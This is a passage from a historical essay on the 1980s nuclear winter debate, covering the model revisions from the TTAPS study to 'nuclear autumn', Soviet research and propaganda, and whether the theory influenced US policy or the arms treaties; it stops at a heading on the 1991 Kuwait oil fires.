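American officials had long acted on their best guess about Soviet thinking, and Weinberger wrote confidently about what Soviet leaders valued most and which threats would influence them. His uncertainty about whether they believed in nuclear winter supports only the conclusion that the United States needed a deterrent that would work on leaders who dismissed it. Sagan also wanted to keep such a deterrent, but a much smaller one. He and Weinberger disagreed about how many warheads it required, and knowing what Soviet leaders thought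 about nuclear winter would not have settled that.

### Doubts about the science and about the scientists

Weinberger objected that the science could not yet predict the size of the effect. He quoted a Pentagon advisory panel, which held that existing knowledge could not rule out either months of freezing or no long-term climatic effects at all. Sagan compared the situation to Russian roulette, arguing that a person who did not know whether one chamber was loaded or five would still not pull the trigger. He also accused officials of a double standard because they planned for the worst case in Soviet behavior but assumed the best case for the climate.

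The revolver analogy is a good argument against starting a nuclear war, which Weinberger also opposed. It is less helpful for deciding how many weapons to keep, because a smaller arsenal might carry risks of its own. Sagan's complaint about double standards is stronger. Weinberger wrote that the government knew too little to evaluate new measures against climatic effects, but also that the possibility of those effects "adds urgency" to programmes the Pentagon already wanted. Evidence strong enough to justify speeding up new weapons would also justify studying which targets would make the most smoke.

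Some of the hostility had less to do with the calculations than with who had made them. Weinberger was courteous to the TTAPS group and said he did not mean his list of their model's deficiencies as criticism. He was harsher about Soviet researchers, whom he found hard to tell from propagandists. According to Scouras and colleagues, some American government scientists and officials were embarrassed that outsiders had discovered an effect they had missed, and their embarrassment turned into resentment and then scepticism. Sagan's disarmament proposals, which Scouras and colleagues call unrealistic, and other scientists' attacks on the morality of deterrence increased the hostility.

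Nuclear planners knew the likely targets, yields and heights of explosion, all of which affect how much burns, whereas the TTAPS group had used averages for whole classes of target. But the case for accurate weapons depended more on whether a limited nuclear war would stay limited, and nobody had expert knowledge of that because there had never been a war between two nuclear powers.

In 1985 Palomar found that American officials drew up detailed attack plans without considering how much smoke and dust each type of target would produce. The following year the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the administration was cautious about changing defence policy in response to nuclear winter, and that most people who thought the theory had implications for policy were outside government.

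## Scientific criticism and revision, 1984–1990

Strategists could debate what nuclear winter meant for policy without settling whether it would happen, but scientists had to address that question directly. Some critics attacked the TTAPS results without running a climate model of their own, most prominently Edward Teller, the physicist S. Fred Singer, the *Nature* editor John Maddox and Russell Seitz, while other scientists built better models. The critics without models identified several real weaknesses, but only the modellers could work out how much each one mattered. They found that smoke could still chill the continents in summer, though less than TTAPS had calculated, and in 1990 the TTAPS group lowered its own estimates.

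Muench, Banta and colleagues followed the dispute for the US Air Force and described it in *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict* (1988). In March 1984 they visited four research centres, including Los Alamos, Livermore and NASA Ames. They reported general agreement that the early researchers had worked responsibly and had chosen mid-range values where data were scarce. Three of the TTAPS authors worked at Ames, so the sample was partly sympathetic to the early work.

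### Heat, rain and fuel

Singer, of the University of Virginia, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in February 1984 that the ground might even get warmer after a nuclear war, because dust and smoke would trap infrared radiation and smouldering ruins would give off heat. In *Nature* that August, he calculated that burning about 300 grams of fuel per square metre each day would release 50 watts per square metre, several times the 8 watts of sunlight left at the darkest point in the TTAPS model.

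Thompson, Schneider and Covey replied that the fires would heat only the areas near them. Averaged over all the land between 30 and 70 degrees north, the fires would add about 1 watt of heat per square metre, while the loss of sunlight would be 200 to 300 watts. They were right, because that land covers about 60 million square kilometres, and burning fuel at Singer's rate across all of it would consume 18 billion tonnes a day. The TTAPS group later estimated that an entire war would burn about 5 billion tonnes.

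Singer's criticism about infrared radiation held up better. The TTAPS group told him that the infrared effects of smoke were too small to matter, but when modellers included them, the ground was 6 or 7°C warmer, though it still cooled a great deal. He also raised coagulation, the clumping of small particles, which the TTAPS model had included but the first three-dimensional models had not. Calculations presented at a Defense Nuclear Agency conference in 1986 suggested that coagulation could cut the smoke's optical depth by up to a factor of three.

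Teller concentrated on rain, asking in *Nature* how much smoke it would wash out in the first days after an attack. Modellers had skipped this period and begun with smoke already spread over a wide area. Clouds form on top of large fires, and in one forest fire a researcher had found fewer of the smallest soot particles in such a cloud. For the Air Force, Banta used a detailed model of a single storm cloud to test how much smoke would be rained out. In most of his runs, rain from the fire's own cloud removed less than 5 percent.

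Researchers learned little from real fires. In August 1985 Turco watched foresters burn 6.4 square kilometres of flattened timber near Chapleau, Ontario. A cloud formed over the smoke, but he saw no rain, and a good deal of smoke escaped from the sides. No aircraft sampled the smoke. Peter Hobbs of the University of Washington had sought money that summer for flights over fires in the American West, but the Defense Nuclear Agency turned him down.

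Patchy smoke was a more serious problem for the TTAPS forecast. A team at the British Meteorological Office simulated a single patch of smoke about 150 kilometres across on a fair June day. The sun heated the smoke, the air around it rose, and within 12 hours a cloud had formed that was absent from the run without smoke. The cloud held enough water to rain. The team could not tell from the model whether the rain would capture the smoke, but such rain might wash out some of it before the patches merged into a continuous layer.

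Critics also doubted how much would burn. Cresson Kearny, a writer on civil defence, argued in *Science* that collapsed buildings would bury their own fuel and that TTAPS had overestimated smoke from wildfires tenfold. The TTAPS team answered that rubble had burned in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and when they recalculated the wildfires, their smoke estimate fell only slightly. But specialists at the 1986 conference presented estimates of urban fuel as low as a third of earlier ones.

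Maddox complained in March 1984 that the TTAPS group had still not published its promised detailed account of its assumptions. He also wrote that it would be hard to refute someone who refused to believe in a long winter after a nuclear war. Three years later, Muench and colleagues thought this was still almost as true. Teller called the theory "dubious rather than robust" but conceded that nuclear winter remained possible.

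### Who was being political?

Seitz (1986) made the most political attack in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, a *Wall Street Journal* article that he later reposted with other material as *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*. He called the Earth in the TTAPS model a "featureless, bone-dry billiard ball", which was a fair description because the model had no geography. He also compared the group's chain of assumptions to 40 coin tosses that all had to come up heads. This comparison was unfair because the assumptions did not all have to be right. Some made the forecast too cold and others made it too mild, and less smoke would reduce the cooling without eliminating it.

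Two of his complaints were harder to answer. Like Maddox, he objected that the supporting data were still unpublished three years after the paper. He also noticed that Sagan, in *Foreign Affairs*, had quoted a prediction from the biologists' *Science* paper that was not in the published version. The prediction was that extinctions at least as severe as those at the end of the age of dinosaurs were likely.

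Seitz quoted several eminent physicists against the theory, and Martin wrote to them to check the quotations. Freeman Dyson did not believe he had ever called the TTAPS paper "an absolutely atrocious piece of science", though he could not prove he hadn't. Richard Feynman could not remember whether his quotation was accurate. Victor Weisskopf did not recall describing the science as "terrible" and thought he might have said "unreliable". Jonathan Katz confirmed that he had called nuclear winter humbug. The TTAPS authors were no more careful than Seitz when they told the *Journal*'s readers that Weisskopf forcefully denied his remark, since he had serious doubts about the science.

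Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with no obvious political stake, wrote in *Nature* in January 1986 that the research had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". He objected that the researchers had not properly quantified their uncertainties and had taken their results to the public before peer review. Schneider, Thompson and Covey replied that the field was advancing in the normal way, with each model correcting the last, and by then they had a good case. Muench and colleagues thought Emanuel's remarks would have been more relevant two years earlier.

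Martin found that many of the people involved had taken similar positions in earlier disputes. Singer had made calculations that annoyed those who thought supersonic aircraft would damage the ozone layer. Paul Ehrlich had long predicted environmental doom, and Maddox was a longtime critic of such predictions. A member of the British team that studied patchy smoke had earlier worked on a study that played down the environmental effects of Concorde. These earlier positions help explain which uncertainties each of them chose to emphasise, though they don't show that any of them was wrong.

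Sagan and Teller came to represent the two sides of the argument. In *An Icy Feud in Planetary Science*, Ross (2022) traces their quarrel to different views of the purpose of science, although he finds that both men considered environmental and social changes to the Earth together. In a later article for the Arms Control Association, Ross reports that Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer". He adds that the theory's harshest opponents were scientists with military ties, especially senior ones at Livermore, who stood to gain from weapons spending.

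Scientists' views on nuclear winter in the 1980s did not generally follow their views on nuclear weapons, although Teller's did. George Rathjens, an MIT professor who chaired the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. Some of the strongest evidence for the theory came from the weapons laboratories.

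### What the weapons laboratories calculated

Livermore scientists finished an internal study in August 1983, four months before the TTAPS paper came out. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, describes the study in *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024). Michael MacCracken, Joyce Penner and their colleagues assumed that about 6,300 warheads totaling 5,300 Mt would burn 13,000 teragrams of fuel. They estimated that the smoke could cut sunlight at the surface of the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool continental land by up to 30°C. They put the average cooling across all northern land at 5 to 10°C and estimated that rainfall over the cooled land would decrease by 20 to 30 percent.

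The group admitted that it had assumed rain would remove smoke at the normal rate, which could not be right in such a disturbed atmosphere, but it could not calculate the true rate. It still judged its results to be in "qualitative accord" with those of TTAPS. Livermore's MacCracken presented similar calculations at a conference in Sicily that month. He had been Teller's doctoral student, and Livermore staff helped Teller with his *Nature* article. According to the National Security Archive, Teller had wanted to refute or weaken the theory. His concession that it might be true therefore carries some weight.

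Sagan had told the public that several independent calculations confirmed the TTAPS findings. Muench and colleagues thought this agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The early groups, including Livermore and a Soviet team, had used the same or similar estimates of the amount of smoke and how strongly it absorbed light. They had also all arrived at optical depths above 3, where more smoke hardly changes the temperature. The calculations confirmed that thick smoke would cause severe cold, but did not independently test whether the smoke would be that thick.

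### Oceans, seasons and rain

In a 1984 study, Covey, Schneider and Thompson of the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado simulated a fixed band of smoke between 30 and 60 degrees north and compared the results with a run without smoke. After 10 to 15 days, the land under the smoke was on average 25°C colder in July, 18°C colder in April and 4°C colder in January.

The oceans made the cooling smaller and less even. Air warmed by the sea moved inland above the surface and mixed downward, so western Europe and the western United States cooled much less than central Asia. The TTAPS group's rough correction for continental interiors would have reduced its baseline drop to about 25°C, the same as NCAR's July figure, though the two calculations used different smoke assumptions. The seasons, which the TTAPS model had left out, made a bigger difference. In January the smoke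 caused only about a sixth as much cooling as in July.

Even the moderating effect of the oceans was uncertain. When Robert Cess and colleagues ran Oregon State University's general circulation model with NCAR's assumptions, the land cooled about 7°C more than in NCAR's model. They suspected that the NCAR model carried too much heat down to the surface.

In 1985 Thompson simulated smoke that the winds could carry, whereas the first NCAR study had kept it fixed in place. His simulation began with 180 teragrams of smoke over the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries, up to a height of 7 kilometres. Sunlight heated the smoke, which rose to 20 kilometres and more and spread as far as 30 degrees south. Within ten days it covered almost everything north of the tropics. Its thickness varied greatly from place to place, but the land cooled nearly as much as in the first study. The model still did not include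 the removal of smoke by rain.

Robert Malone and colleagues at Los Alamos doubled the number of layers in NCAR's model to about 20 and also let simulated precipitation wash out smoke wherever it fell. The table compares the average July cooling the two groups simulated on land between 30 and 60 degrees north. The figures are approximate, and NCAR averaged over days 10 to 15 while Los Alamos averaged over the first two weeks.

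| Smoke | NCAR, without rainout | Los Alamos, with rainout |
|---|---|---|
| 60 Tg | 14°C | 10°C |
| 170–180 Tg | 23°C | 20°C |
| 500–540 Tg | 26°C | 30°C |

As in the one-dimensional models, cooling was not proportional to the amount of smoke. In Thompson's runs, increasing the smoke from 180 to 540 teragrams added only 3°C of cooling, while reducing it from 180 to 60 teragrams lessened the cooling by 9°C.

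Rain reduced the cooling less than Singer and Teller had expected. In the Los Alamos run with 170 teragrams of smoke in July, about 40 percent washed out in the first six days, but removal then slowed sharply. After 40 days, 36 percent was still in the air, and at the rate of removal by then, this remainder would have taken another six months to shrink by 63 percent. The smoke had heated the air by up to 100°C at a height of 15 kilometres over the Arctic, and this heating lowered the bottom of the stratosphere by 5 to 7 kilometres. Most of the remaining smoke was above that new boundary, in air too dry and stable for rain clouds. Sagan had predicted in 1983 that heated smoke would last longer than in his group's model, and the simulation at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, showed how this could happen.

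The same mechanism was weak in winter and for small amounts of smoke. In the January simulation, only 14 percent of the 170 teragrams remained after 40 days. When Malone's group simulated just 5 teragrams in July, 7 percent remained.

Smaller corrections reduced the predicted cooling in some cases and increased it in others. Teller had complained that the models used constant average sunlight instead of a cycle of day and night. Cess found that a real daily cycle would let 55 watts per square metre of sunlight reach the ground under moderately thick smoke, compared with 41 under constant sunlight and 250 in clear weather. But the NCAR model also ignored scattering, which cancelled about half of that error. Dust from ground bursts, which the three-dimensional models had left out, made the surface about 8°C colder in one test.

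### How much smoke?

Better climate models could not make up for poor estimates of smoke. In *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (*Nature*, November 1986), Penner reviewed the published values for each quantity that determines the smoke's optical depth. She concluded that the values varied so widely that they could lead to predictions of either fairly minor or massive effects on climate.

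Muench and colleagues showed how widely estimates of the smoke's effect on sunlight could vary. They multiplied together estimates of urban fuel, the share that burns, the smoke it gives off and how much light the smoke blocks, using low, middle and high values for each. They assumed that rain removed half of the smoke and that the rest spread over half the Northern Hemisphere. The resulting optical depths were 0.2, 2 and 10, at which the ground would get 82 percent, 14 percent and almost none of its normal direct sunlight.

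The smoke's starting height was also unknown. Penner and two colleagues had calculated that a fire as intense as the wartime firestorms would send smoke up to 8 or 10 kilometres. A fire with about 15 percent of that heat would leave almost all of it below 4 kilometres, where rain could reach it, and Muench and colleagues thought most burning modern cities would be closer to the weaker fire. When Malone's group at Los Alamos ran its model with all the smoke starting between 2 and 5 kilometres, the share left after 40 days fell only from 36 to 32 percent in July, because the sun lifted much of the smoke anyway. In January it fell from 14 to 4 percent.

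### Nuclear autumn

In the summer of 1986 Thompson and Schneider (1986) published *Nuclear winter reappraised* in *Foreign Affairs*, which had carried Sagan's essay. Their latest model was the first to combine rainout, coagulation, scattering, infrared effects and dust. For the same amount of smoke, it produced much less cooling than earlier models, and the infrared effect alone warmed the ground by about 6°C. According to *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*, Schneider had told a meeting that February that July temperatures in the middle of the United States might stay above 10°C even after a severe war of 6,500 Mt. At such temperatures, the American Midwest would be as cool as in autumn but would not have months of freezing weather.

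People soon summed up the result as "nuclear autumn" or "nuclear fall". Thompson and Schneider had given up the most extreme forecasts. Seitz quotes them as writing that the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the original theory now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". In the next issue of *Foreign Affairs* they also rejected Sagan's threshold, because the cooling would vary so much by location and nobody knew what the targets would be. This damaged his argument for deep cuts more than the milder temperatures did, since he had based the size of the cuts on the threshold.

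Rathjens and his MIT colleague Ronald Siegel wrote to the journal that even "nuclear fall" might be an overstatement, because the most reasonable estimate of the smoke was only 60 million tonnes. They thought the subject diverted attention from the other effects of nuclear war. Thompson and Schneider disagreed. In their model, land in the tropics and subtropics between 10 and 30 degrees north cooled by only 3.5°C, but they warned that the monsoon might fail there and cause mass starvation. They were even willing to keep the name "nuclear winter" if it covered darkness, fallout and pollution as well as cold.

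Sagan objected that Thompson and Schneider's graph exaggerated the difference from TTAPS by showing the TTAPS temperatures without the correction for oceans. They answered that the difference would be large even with the correction. Sagan also thought they had started the smoke too low and let rain remove it too early. Turco did not dispute their results, but he pointed out that a summer only 5 to 10°C colder than usual would severely damage farming. Turco's reply was more useful than Sagan's because it based the case for alarm on damage to crops rather than on freezing temperatures in summer.

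### From freezing to famine

In December 1984 the National Research Council's 18-member committee, chaired by George Carrier of Harvard, had cautiously concluded that severe climatic effects over large areas were clearly possible within the range of uncertainty. The committee assumed that rain would promptly remove half of the smoke. Given Banta's results, that fraction looks too high if it covers only rain from the fires' own clouds, but Muench and colleagues found it reasonable if it includes later rain on patches of smoke that had not yet merged. The report avoided the phrase "nuclear winter", though according to Seitz the press release used it in the headline.

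SCOPE, whose two volumes appeared around the beginning of 1986, moved the emphasis from temperature to food. It calculated how sensitive crops are to cold, dim light and drought, and found that a couple of summer months only 2 to 4°C colder than normal, combined with less sunlight, less rain and disrupted transport, could starve perhaps a billion people. It concluded that more people might die outside the warring countries than in them. This conclusion still held after the revisions of 1986, because even a nuclear autumn would cool the main grain regions by more than 2 to 4°C.

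SCOPE made a strong case that modest cooling would be disastrous, but it could not settle how much smoke a nuclear war would produce. Published estimates still differed as widely as Penner had found in November 1986. Thomas Malone therefore went too far when he later argued in a letter to *The Scientist* that the SCOPE study had resolved the scientific issue.

The General Accounting Office told Congress in March 1986 that nuclear winter was a plausible theory with major uncertainties about the war, the fires and the climate models. Research had revealed little about how smoke from a nuclear war would affect sunlight. The auditors also criticised the government's new research programme, which linked work at several laboratories, because its plan lacked the necessary controls between agencies. In 1988 another government study projected a "severe disruption" of food production and distribution,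 according to documents collected by the National Security Archive. That year Muench and colleagues reached a similar view for the Air Force. They expected less cooling for a given amount of smoke than scientists had in 1983, but they were more certain that a war would make life harder for survivors far from the fighting.

The TTAPS group published its own revision in *Science* in January 1990. It now expected a full-scale war in midsummer to cool the northern mid-latitudes by an average of 10 to 20°C. The 1983 paper had predicted land temperatures of minus 15 to minus 25°C, a drop of 28 to 38°C from the model's starting point, or about 20 to 27°C inland after the correction for oceans. Malcolm Browne of the *New York Times*, in an article reprinted in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*, understated the revision by giving the earlier forecast as a drop of 15 to 25°C.

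Turco told Browne that the basic physics had proved correct and only the size of the effects had moderated. He also said he had never believed that nuclear winter alone could wipe out humanity, and attributed that speculation to others, including Sagan. Schneider still preferred the term "nuclear fall" but said the TTAPS numbers had more or less converged with his own.

The main dispute was now about how much fuel a war would burn. The TTAPS group assumed 5,075 teragrams, well under half of Livermore's 1983 estimate. Richard Small, a fire specialist at a research company in Los Angeles, had added up the contents of American buildings from blueprints and other records. He found that at most 1,475 teragrams would burn in the United States, even if every Soviet weapon worked and everything combustible caught fire, and that there was less to burn in Europe and the Soviet Union. If all three regions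 had as much fuel as the United States, the total would still be only about 4,400 teragrams.

### The worst case or the most likely one

As Martin saw it, the TTAPS group and the biologists needed only to show that a catastrophe was possible, while their critics wanted to know the most likely outcome. This difference over the burden of proof also explains why most critics never built a model. They thought the other side had to prove its case, so they could just point to what it had left out.

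Both sides could then cite the same uncertainty. If the optical depth might be anywhere from 0.2 to 10, people worried about the worst case could see a real chance of darkness at noon, while those who demanded proof could answer that nobody had shown it would happen. Better models could not settle what level of risk should count. They narrowed the disagreement only where they ruled out an outcome, such as a hard freeze spreading across otherwise mild continents after a January war.

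Sagan made his own position harder to defend by opening his *Foreign Affairs* essay with the statement that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. Seitz quoted the sentence at the start of his attack. The evidence never met that standard for a forecast of human extinction, but it was much better for the warning that a summer war could ruin the northern harvest. In 1990 Rathjens still doubted the TTAPS group, yet when he put Small's smoke estimates into a standard model, he got a midsummer cooling of about 9°C. That was only 1°C below the bottom of the TTAPS range, and more than twice the cooling that SCOPE had linked to the starvation of perhaps a billion people.

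## Soviet research and the effect on government policy

Soviet scientists who endorsed nuclear winter in 1983 strengthened Sagan's case, because he could tell audiences that researchers on both sides of the Cold War had independently reached the same result. American intelligence analysts doubted this and suspected the Soviet government was using the idea as propaganda. Some nuclear winter scientists later claimed the theory had contributed to the arms cuts at the end of the Cold War.

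### Two Soviet models

Vladimir Aleksandrov, a mathematician at the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre in Moscow, came to climate research because his government was interested in American computers. According to *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, his superiors moved him from plasma physics to climatology in 1976 and sent him to the United States in 1978 to study climate models. He went back in 1980 and 1982, and NCAR let him use its Cray-1 supercomputer. In April 1983 he attended the closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on the TTAPS draft. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, probably set him to work on nuclear winter that year, and by August he and Georgiy Stenchikov had results to present at a conference in Sicily.

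They were the first to apply a three-dimensional general circulation model to the problem. Goure traced the model to an American design that RAND had documented in 1971. The model was very coarse, with two layers of air divided into boxes spanning 12 degrees of latitude and 15 of longitude, so about eight boxes covered the contiguous United States. The Academy's computer needed 40 hours to simulate one year, which Aleksandrov estimated a Cray-1 could do in about eight minutes. He told Goure that his team consisted of some 20 mathematicians and computer scientists "and not a single meteorologist".

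The model predicted cooling of about 40°C in the United States, whereas NCAR's first study found average cooling of 25°C for northern mid-latitude land in July. The difference arose partly because Aleksandrov and Stenchikov treated dust as if it were as dark as smoke and assumed that the mixture absorbed all the sunlight it intercepted. The intelligence analysts thought 50 to 70 percent was more reasonable. They calculated that the Soviet assumptions were equivalent to about 700 million tonnes of smoke, three times the TTAPS baseline. But tripling the smoke made little difference in Thompson's later runs at NCAR, so much of the gap probably came from the model itself.

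Georgy Golitsyn, of the Academy's Institute of Atmospheric Physics, had studied dust storms on Mars, as had some of the TTAPS scientists. He and Alexander Ginzburg modelled a planet as two layers, the air and the ground, each with its own temperature, and argued that smoke would affect Earth in the same way that dust affects Mars. Such a model can show the direction and rough size of the effect, but it has no winds, oceans or seasons. Golitsyn had told a conference in Moscow in May 1983 that no existing numerical model could calculate the total effect of a nuclear war on the atmosphere.

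### How independent were the results?

Golitsyn's physics was largely his own, but he took from Crutzen and Birks the assumption that a million square kilometres of forest would burn. Aleksandrov borrowed both his model and his smoke estimates. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan thanked his Soviet colleagues for "organizing independent confirmation" of the danger, but in a footnote he called Aleksandrov's simulation "still very crude".

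At the Washington conference on 1 November 1983, he asked the scientists on the satellite link from Moscow for the sizes of debris particles from Soviet nuclear tests, measurements of smoke from large Soviet fires, and their views on which kinds of war were likely. A tense pause followed, according to Goure. Yuri Izrael, who ran the state weather service, replied that the discussions should continue. Another scientist suggested using test data in joint work, but the Soviet side never supplied any. Goure had already asked Velikhov in private why there was no independent Soviet data, and Velikhov had answered, "we use your data, we just interpret it our way".

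Secrecy probably explains much of this. Soviet war plans and casualty estimates were classified, and American analysts believed that senior officials had vetoed joint experiments that Soviet scientists wanted. The Soviet scientist Kirill Kondratyev did use measurements made after the atmospheric nuclear tests of the early 1960s. He estimated that nitrogen dioxide from those tests had cooled the Earth by about half a degree, then scaled this up to the war scenario in *Ambio* and calculated a cooling of 9.5°C without any smoke. Western scientists doubted that the gas could have such an effect.

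Turco called Aleksandrov's study "a very weak piece of work" and "a primitive rendition of an obsolete US model". He and Thompson later withdrew their criticisms and said that the Soviet model had the same weaknesses as all the others. *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* described the Soviet research as "more replication than verification", though it noted that a few Western scientists considered the research original.

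The analysts were mostly right. The Soviet work added nothing on the amount of smoke, which mattered most. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov did address whether winds and warm oceans would keep the continents from freezing, which the TTAPS model could not. Their answer was useful, but it was weak evidence because their model contained so much smoke, and NCAR soon produced a better answer.

The extent of Soviet contact with the TTAPS group is uncertain. Goure and the TTAPS authors said Aleksandrov was the only Soviet scientist at the Cambridge meeting, but the intelligence analysts' chronology lists Golitsyn instead. If Golitsyn attended, the TTAPS authors were wrong on one of the points they used to deny Seitz's "playing with toys" story.

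### Propaganda and sincere concern

The analysts concluded that Moscow's main interest in nuclear winter was political. They thought Moscow wanted to persuade foreign scientists, who might then persuade their own governments to reduce arsenals and stop building new weapons. Between August and October 1984, Soviet broadcasts and press releases for foreigners mentioned nuclear winter about once a week. At some conferences, visitors found that their Soviet hosts had already drafted the final report. Soviet claims also went far beyond the research. In August 1984 Nikita Moiseyev, the deputy director of the Computing Centre, said that a war of only 100 to 150 Mt would end life on Earth.

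Goure made a similar case to Congress that year. In testimony quoted by Scouras and colleagues, he said that Soviet sources drew only one policy lesson from nuclear winter, which was that war must be prevented and the United States therefore had to accept all Soviet arms control proposals. He saw no public sign that the theory had affected Soviet strategy or civil defence.

Soviet scientists were less certain in private. Some admitted to Western colleagues that errors in their work had made the results too severe, yet they went on presenting those results in public. Mikhail Budyko, a leading Soviet climatologist, complained that researchers were duplicating each other's work, and Kondratyev thought Aleksandrov had drawn conclusions his limited research could not support. Goure found no such criticism in Soviet publications. The analysts called the public position dishonest, but acknowledged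 that others had also overstated nuclear winter.

The Soviet government could have exploited the idea of nuclear winter and still taken it seriously. Velikhov said that he had personally briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and a former chief of the general staff, and the analysts believed that the leaders had been briefed. If he was telling the truth, some senior officials were hearing about nuclear winter as a possible military problem. They had reason to listen, because prevailing winds would carry smoke from Europe and America to the Soviet Union sooner than smoke from Soviet cities would reach the United States. The analysts did not know what the leaders privately thought. They suggested watching for larger emergency food stocks, since a government that believed in nuclear winter would have to plan for about a year of survival instead of about 30 days.

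Soviet dissidents had no reason to repeat government propaganda, and some used the theory against the government. Knoblauch describes how Vladimir Brodsky and the Moscow Trust Group, an unofficial peace group, held demonstrations to publicise nuclear winter. The authorities tried Brodsky for "aggravated hooliganism" and imprisoned him. The government had promoted the theory abroad while telling its own citizens little about it, which supports the American suspicion of its motives. But Brodsky's willingness to go to prison is good evidence that at least some people in the Soviet Union were sincere.

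Aleksandrov disappeared on 31 March 1985 while visiting Spain for a conference of local governments that had declared themselves nuclear-free zones. Acquaintances in Madrid gave conflicting accounts of how hard he had resisted when he was driven towards the Soviet embassy. Some people speculated that he had defected, others that Soviet agents had seized him because he planned to renounce nuclear winter. In 1987 a senior KGB officer accused the CIA of holding him. His American colleagues, including Alan Robock, at first agreed to keep quiet in case he had defected, which Robock later regretted. The National Security Archive notes that the case was never solved, so his disappearance is not evidence for or against his research. Stenchikov continued the research and later worked with Robock on new simulations.

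### What American officials did

Declassified documents show that some American officials took nuclear winter more seriously than their public statements implied. The Defense Nuclear Agency was at first reluctant to fund a large research programme. In a February 1984 briefing, two months after the TTAPS paper was published, its staff described "serious potential for severe consequences" for weather and climate, along with very large uncertainties. One chart labelled the cooling "atmospheric trauma". The staff listed about two dozen laboratories, universities and contractors that might take part in the research, and warned that the research would reduce the uncertainties but not solve every problem.

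When Neil Kinnock, the leader of Britain's Labour Party, mentioned nuclear winter to President Reagan on 14 February 1984, Reagan agreed that it was "theoretically possible". A year later he publicly recalled the eruption of Tambora and asked what a full nuclear exchange would do if a single volcano could cause famine. In footage shown by Retro Report, he said that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war would have no victor because "we would wipe out the Earth as we know it".

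Reagan's policies are harder to connect to the theory. Scouras and colleagues write that he used nuclear winter to justify his missile defence programme, but he had announced that programme seven months before Sagan's article in *Parade*. In his report to Congress, Weinberger likewise treated possible climatic effects as support for existing Pentagon policies. The report was 17 pages long, and Senator William Cohen, who had asked for a thorough evaluation, doubted that one was possible in that length.

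Research money was also short. According to the National Security Archive, an interagency committee considered spending $50 million over five years, but the agencies cut this to a few million dollars in new funds, with no further commitment. The White House science office was annoyed when the General Accounting Office discussed the funding openly in its 1986 report. In 1988 another interagency committee, on radiation research, sponsored a review of SCOPE's volume on farming and ecology. The review found that SCOPE had, if anything, understated the damage that the atmospheric effects of a nuclear war would do to agriculture and food supplies. Although this was a warning about famine from within the government, it attracted little attention.

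The clearest evidence that war planning did not change comes from the work of Harold Brode, a physicist whose research on fires the TTAPS group had cited. By the late 1980s he had developed methods for predicting fire damage that planners could have used alongside their estimates of blast damage. Officials at the Pentagon and at the nuclear bomber and missile headquarters in Omaha considered adopting them but decided not to, partly because of cost but mainly because they could achieve the required damage without counting fire.

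### Did nuclear winter help to cut the arsenals?

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that eliminated their countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. A second treaty, START, followed in 1991 and limited strategic weapons. The best evidence that nuclear winter contributed to these treaties is Gorbachev's own testimony. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, told Retro Report that Gorbachev "certainly has testified" that nuclear winter increased his concern about nuclear war and the arms race.

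This is a second-hand report of what Gorbachev said about his own motives, and he had other strong reasons to disarm. The Soviet economy was weak, and military spending made it worse. Looking back, he might well have preferred to emphasise a scientific warning about the fate of humanity rather than these economic problems. Even if he remembered his motives accurately, the warning could have made him more concerned about nuclear war without leading him to give up particular weapons.

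Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had a significant effect on the arms reductions. They called it "particularly speculative" to claim that the theory was a major factor in ending the Cold War or in the large cuts that followed. The terms of the treaties support their caution. Reagan had proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981. In May 1982, a month before Crutzen and Birks published their paper, he proposed limiting each side to about 5,000 warheads on ballistic missiles. START set that limit at 4,900, far above Sagan's threshold.

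The main change between 1982 and 1987 was that Moscow became willing to accept such terms, and nuclear winter could have contributed to that. The American assessments from the time cannot rule it out. The intelligence analysts predicted in December 1984 that the theory would not change Soviet weapons policy, but Gorbachev came to power the following March. Goure finished his study less than three months later, too early to judge how the new leader would behave.

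Historians disagree about how much influence the theory had. According to Knoblauch, Lawrence Badash, who wrote the most comprehensive history of the subject, considered nuclear winter plausible but thought it did little to shape policy. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, takes a middle position. He argues that other historians have been too quick to dismiss it as a political movement, because it influenced the debate over nuclear weapons in the United States and resonated in the Soviet Union. In both countries it gave scientists a way to challenge what their governments said about nuclear war. According to Knoblauch, Rubinson concludes that Congress largely ignored the theory while some Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, listened, and that it was one of many causes of the Cold War's end.

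Rubinson is a little unfair to Congress, which held several hearings, demanded two reports from the Pentagon and passed a law requiring talks with the Soviet Union about joint research. Otherwise, he has a good case that nuclear winter affected public debate, since Reagan, Kinnock, Velikhov and Brodsky all used it in arguments about nuclear weapons. His case that it helped end the Cold War is weaker. Historians would need records showing that nuclear winter affected a particular Soviet decision about weapons, but Rubinson relied mostly on private collections, including scientists' papers.

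## The Kuwait oil fires and the loss of interest, 1991–2006

In January 1991 Iraqi forces occupying Kuwait began setting fire to its oil installations, and several nuclear winter researchers publicly forecast what the smoke would do to the climate. For the first time, scientists could check a forecast made with nuclear winter methods against a very large real fire. The forecast was badly wrong beyond the Persian Gulf. By 1994 research on nuclear winter had almost stopped, though most of the decline came before the fires.

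### Forecasts for a burning oil field

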